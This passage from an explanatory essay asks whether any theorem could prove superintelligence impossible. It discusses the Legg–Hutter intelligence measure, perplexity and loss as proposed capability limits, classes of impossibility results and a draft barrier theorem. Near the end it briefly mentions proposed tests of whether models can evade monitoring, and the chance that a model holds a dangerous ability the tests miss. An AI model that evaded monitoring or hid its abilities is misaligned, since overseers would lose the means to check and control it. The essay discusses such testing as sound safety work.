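5. It has to place the ceiling near the human level. Lloyd's physical limits are real ceilings, but they are far too high to rule out superintelligence.
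6. It has to pass the known-success test. The same proof must not rule out people, institutions or existing AI, as the Ingenia proof would rule out training a program to label photographs.
7. Its assumptions have to be proved or testable. Physicists could test Carnot's assumption that perpetual motion is impossible, but not von Neumann's rule about averages.

Only a theorem that blocks existence has to place a ceiling near the human level.

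### The Legg–Hutter measure

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to define intelligence in a way that applies equally to people, animals and machines. They set out the idea briefly in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* and at length in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). An agent π acts in an environment μ, which responds to its actions and pays it rewards that add up to at most 1. Let V(π, μ) be the total reward the agent can expect, and let K(μ) be the environment's Kolmogorov complexity. The agent's intelligence is then

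Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every computable environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most.

This measure is precise and applies to every possible agent. AIXI, an ideal agent that no computer can run, provably gets the highest possible score, because it chooses whatever brings the most expected reward under exactly these weights. So it is already a theorem that no agent is more intelligent than AIXI by this measure. But nobody knows how far below AIXI people score, so the theorem does not help to decide whether superintelligence is possible.

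A ceiling close to the human score would not rule out superintelligence either. An environment whose shortest description is 1,000 bits long has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰¹. If a machine succeeded perfectly in a million such environments where people fail completely, this would add less than 10⁻²⁹⁵ to its score. If medicine and engineering take more than 1,000 bits to describe, a machine could greatly outperform people at both and still score almost the same.

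The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure complexity. We could choose a language in which a one-bit program describes an environment that gives the full reward to an agent that never acts, and nothing to an agent that does. This environment has a weight of 1/2, and all the others together have at most 1/2. An agent that never acts then scores at least 1/2, and no agent that acts in this environment can score higher.

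Legg and Hutter justify favouring simple environments by Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that justification. Legg acknowledges in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) that their definition of intelligence is also hard to turn into a practical test, because a computer can only approach an agent's true score in the limit.

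### Perplexity as a yardstick

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about a measure that is much easier to calculate. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would choose to obey these limits, unlike laws of nature, but the limits also require a quantity that reliably limits ability. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, OpenAI considers perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ and wants to use it alongside other tests.

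Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token in text it has not seen. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing between four equally likely options. Developers usually report the logarithm, also called the loss. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki gives a log-perplexity on OpenAI's own code of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability of a correct token rose from about 37% to 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.7, but does not know what they will be.

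Anthropic's chief science officer replied in December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it to set a limit. One is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the figures for four OpenAI models, with scores from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks:

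| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A barrier theorem needs an upper bound on what a model can do, but Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set only a lower bound. For example, a rule against losses below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3.

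机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the post, describes the other drawbacks. A developer can make a model's loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, for instance by changing how training ends. A limit on loss could also push developers towards smaller models with more intensive reinforcement learning, which may be less safe.

Loss has a proved floor, but that floor does not establish a limit on ability. If a programmer picks a name at random from four options, no model can predict it more than a quarter of the time, and the average of all such uncertainty is the lowest loss any model can reach. Pachocki does not know where this floor is, and expects small reductions in loss near it to bring large gains in intelligence. A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose that one token in a million depends on solving a hard mathematical problem, and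 a model raises the probability it gives to the correct token in those cases from 1% to 99%. Its average loss falls by only about 0.000005.

Scores are also hard to compare between developers because, as thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, they depend on the data and on how a model divides text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so changing how text is divided can raise a model's loss without making the model worse. The same post quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level.

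Training compute is not a reliable proxy for capability. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most capable, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that better algorithms had contributed more than extra compute. Indexes that combine benchmarks include the effects of reinforcement learning, but their units are partly arbitrary. The forum post *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares these indexes to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in ability as going from 85 to 100. A barrier theorem could avoid this problem by comparing machines with people directly, task by task.

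### Which kinds of result could qualify

*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) sorts more than 40 results into five groups by mechanism. Deductive results include the theorems of Gödel, Löb and Rice. The paper concludes that these rule out only 100% guarantees, which a superintelligence can do without. Inductive results, such as the "no free lunch" theorems, concern learning from limited data and lose their force when the problems have structure a learner can use.

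In another group of theorems, different causes produce the same data, so it's impossible to tell them apart from that data, however much there is. Suppose that in every record, a switch and a lamp are either both on or both off. You can't tell from the records whether the switch controls the lamp or something else controls both. But you could find out by flipping the switch and watching the lamp, so a limit of this kind may not apply to a system that runs experiments.

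Trade-off theorems show that certain desirable properties cannot all hold at once. For example, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options meets every condition on a short list of reasonable ones. Such theorems rule out a perfect system, but a system can be far from perfect and still be much better than people.

The remaining group, intractability, is the most promising because it concerns what any system can do with limited time, memory and energy. However, Brcic and Yampolskiy describe the known physical limits as "quite loose", and bounds from complexity theory usually concern the worst case.

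None of the results Brcic and Yampolskiy list rules out superintelligence. Many concern how well people could predict, explain or control one. It is easy to read too much into such results. For example, they point out that the proof of Yampolskiy's theorem on the uncontrollability of AI applies equally to controlling another person, or even oneself. The theorem excludes a perfect form of control, but people direct employees and keep resolutions fairly well without it.

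Guerzhoy classifies sceptical arguments about language models by what they claim a machine cannot do. The classification concerns human-level language, but it also helps show what each kind of argument would rule out if it were proved.

| Claim | Example | What a proof would block |
|---|---|---|
| No ordinary computer can do it at all | Penrose on human understanding | Existence, on ordinary computers |
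| No ordinary computer can do it in a feasible time | The philosopher Jerry Fodor on the "frame problem" | Existence, on ordinary computers |
| No such model can learn it from a feasible amount of data | Van Rooij and colleagues on human behaviour | A route |
| This kind of network cannot represent it | Minsky and Papert on perceptrons | A route |
| It is not a computation | The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller on meaning | Unclear, because the claim resists formal statement |

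The frame problem is to work out which of countless facts an action leaves unchanged. It is intractable in general, but people don't solve it perfectly either. Guerzhoy therefore treats Fodor's argument as claiming that human-level language *may* be intractable, which requires less evidence than claiming that it is.

Many of the arguments are about learning. Proving them would rule out only one route to superintelligence, since another kind of system might learn the task or might not need to learn it from the same data. Claims about learning can at least be tested. In 2020, Bender and Koller predicted that no model trained only on text could complete "Three plus five equals". GPT-3, released that year, could do simple addition.

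### A draft theorem

Suppose that one AI system greatly outperforms people in medicine and law, and another does so in physics and engineering. A program that sends each question to the right system outperforms people in all four subjects. Because a barrier theorem has to cover teams, it is not enough to show that every individual system has a weakness. There must be particular subjects in which no system can do much better than people. If "virtually all" subjects means at least 95% of them, the strongest candidate for a theorem that blocks existence is something like this:

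> In more than 5% of intellectual subjects, no system that people could build with resources B beats the best human experts on 90% or more of typical tasks.

"Beats" only requires judging which of two results is better, so the draft needs no numerical scale of intelligence. B is a budget covering hardware, energy, time, data and experiments, much like the budgets in Majumdar's definition of general intelligence. Without a budget, the theorem would be false for any finite list of questions that have a best answer, because a program could contain a table of the answers. There are about 10¹⁴³¹ possible strings of 1,000 letters and spaces, so nobody could build a table for all questions of that length. The theorem has to be about what people can build, because such programs exist in the abstract.

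The phrase "more than 5% of intellectual subjects" needs an agreed definition, not a proof. A human-level ceiling is easy to prove for some activities. Nobody can guess the tosses of a fair coin more than half the time on average, and nobody can beat a careful player at noughts and crosses. Someone who listed 1,000 such games as subjects could meet the 5% requirement without showing anything of interest. The list should therefore come from work that people already do, perhaps weighted by how many people do it.

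Nobody has proved that no system people could build would be superintelligent. Such a proof would have to cover designs that nobody has thought of. Carnot did this for heat engines by showing that any engine more efficient than a reversible one would make perpetual motion possible. Nobody has found a similar impossibility that would follow from a better diagnosis or a better bridge.

The draft's phrase "the best human experts" doesn't specify whether the experts work alone or how long they have. A research institute can do things that none of its members could do alone, so a proof that nothing can greatly outperform an individual would fail the known-success test. A machine that was no better than an expert but ran 100 times as fast could put 100 days of thought into a task due tomorrow. So unless the theorem also rules out human-level machines, it can hold only in subjects where experts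 gain very little from extra time or colleagues. Researchers could test this by giving some experts a day and others several months. If the second group did much better in a subject, the ceiling there would be well above what an expert can do in a day.

*"On 90% or more."* In subjects where luck matters a lot, a better system might win only 55% of single comparisons but would still win the majority of 1,000 about 99.9% of the time. The tasks therefore have to include long projects, such as managing investments for years. A proof would have to show that small advantages do not build up over such projects, and that proof is also missing.

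A proof about "typical tasks" needs a mathematical description of the cases that doctors or engineers actually meet, and a bound on how well any system could handle most of them. Such bounds exist for artificial tasks like guessing coin tosses, but for real professions both the description and the bound are missing. Guerzhoy similarly argues that sceptical arguments are far from proof, even when someone can state them precisely, because cognitive science is not developed enough and worst-case results do not cover the average case.

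Forecasting chaotic systems may be the best candidate for a real subject with a low ceiling on performance. Suppose errors in a weather forecast double every two days. To forecast 20 days further ahead with the same accuracy, we would need measurements about 1,000 times as precise (2¹⁰ = 1,024). A more intelligent forecaster would still need those measurements. But long-range forecasts are a small part of intellectual work, and a superintelligence could sometimes choose a plan that works whatever the weather.

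### What a proof checker cannot check

A computer could check that each step of a proof follows from the definitions and assumptions, but not whether those definitions and assumptions describe the world. Suppose we define a system as superintelligent if it can decide whether any given program halts. Turing's argument then proves that no program is superintelligent, and a proof checker would accept it, even though the definition has nothing to do with outperforming people.

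A theorem can also be true because nothing satisfies its assumptions. If a self-improving machine that uses no energy cannot exist, the statement that every such machine stops improving at the human level is true, because it has no exceptions. The statement that every such machine becomes infinitely intelligent is true for the same reason. A barrier theorem should therefore be accompanied by an example of at least one real system that satisfies its assumptions.

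Writing a proof in a form a computer can check helps expose some mistakes. It would have exposed the gap Guerzhoy found in the proof of the Ingenia theorem, because van Rooij and colleagues would have had to state exactly which data the learning method must handle.

Evidence has to show that the theorem applies to real machines. Brcic and Yampolskiy observe that we do not know the axioms of the physical world, so any theorem about real machines depends on a description of physics that could be wrong. Web Directions suggests asking what a proof models, what it assumes, whether real systems meet the assumptions, and whether the paper itself disclaims the strong reading of its result. Readers can also test a theorem's definitions on familiar cases. For example, a definition of superhuman ability is flawed if it does not count a modern chess program as superhuman at chess.

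### The burden of proof

Sceptics can reply that nobody has proved superintelligence possible either. The lack of a barrier theorem does not show that it is. They can also hold its advocates to the same standard of precision. Majumdar argues that "human-level intelligence" is not a well-defined target, because people differ in ability, education and access to tools, and no standard human exists to compare a machine with. A company that promises human-level AI should therefore specify the tasks, resources and people it has in mind.

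One working superintelligence would prove that superintelligence is possible, even if nobody could explain why it worked, but no number of failed attempts would prove it impossible. Guerzhoy thinks that if anyone ever demonstrates a human-level language system, they will probably do so before anyone formally proves that it is human-level, let alone proves that such a system is possible. The lack of a possibility proof is therefore weak evidence against superintelligence, since we would not expect such a proof in advance.

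Stronger claims also need stronger support. Claiming that superintelligence is impossible requires a theorem or a very strong physical argument, whereas claiming that it may be impossible requires only reasons for doubt. Likewise, a forecast that it will arrive within five years needs much more support than a claim that it might. Governments and developers can take precautions without settling the matter, just as homeowners buy insurance without proof that their houses will burn down.

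### The case for narrower theorems

A theorem that applies only under certain conditions is much easier to prove, and engineers can use it to work out what to change. Brcic and Yampolskiy value impossibility results mainly for narrowing the search for methods that work. The mathematics of model collapse, for example, shows how much outside data a model needs to keep correcting itself.

Kaplan finds that loss gives no upper bound on what a model can do, and one useful theorem would supply that bound. It might show that a model cannot design a more capable successor without help if its loss is above a certain level and it has had no more than a certain amount of reinforcement learning. Developers could then set a limit and know what it would prevent. Nobody has such a theorem. Faisal reports that Kaplan instead proposes combining a capability index, measurements of how much AI speeds up AI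 research, and tests of whether models can evade monitoring. Outside auditors working inside the companies would check the results. Tests can reveal a dangerous ability, but a model might have that ability even if the tests don't reveal it.

Conditional limits on pace are easier to prove. If each generation of AI takes at least a month to produce and is at most twice as capable as the last, capability can rise at most 4,096-fold (2¹²) in a year. If each generation is at most 10% more capable, the limit is about threefold. The difficulty is in knowing that these conditions will hold.

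People might be able to make one of these conditions hold. Faisal describes a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that companies wait a set number of days after training a new frontier model before using it for AI research. If every company waited 30 days, Ord's result would rule out infinite growth by any fixed date. The guarantee would last only as long as every developer followed the rule, and it would not limit how much more capable each new model could be than the last.
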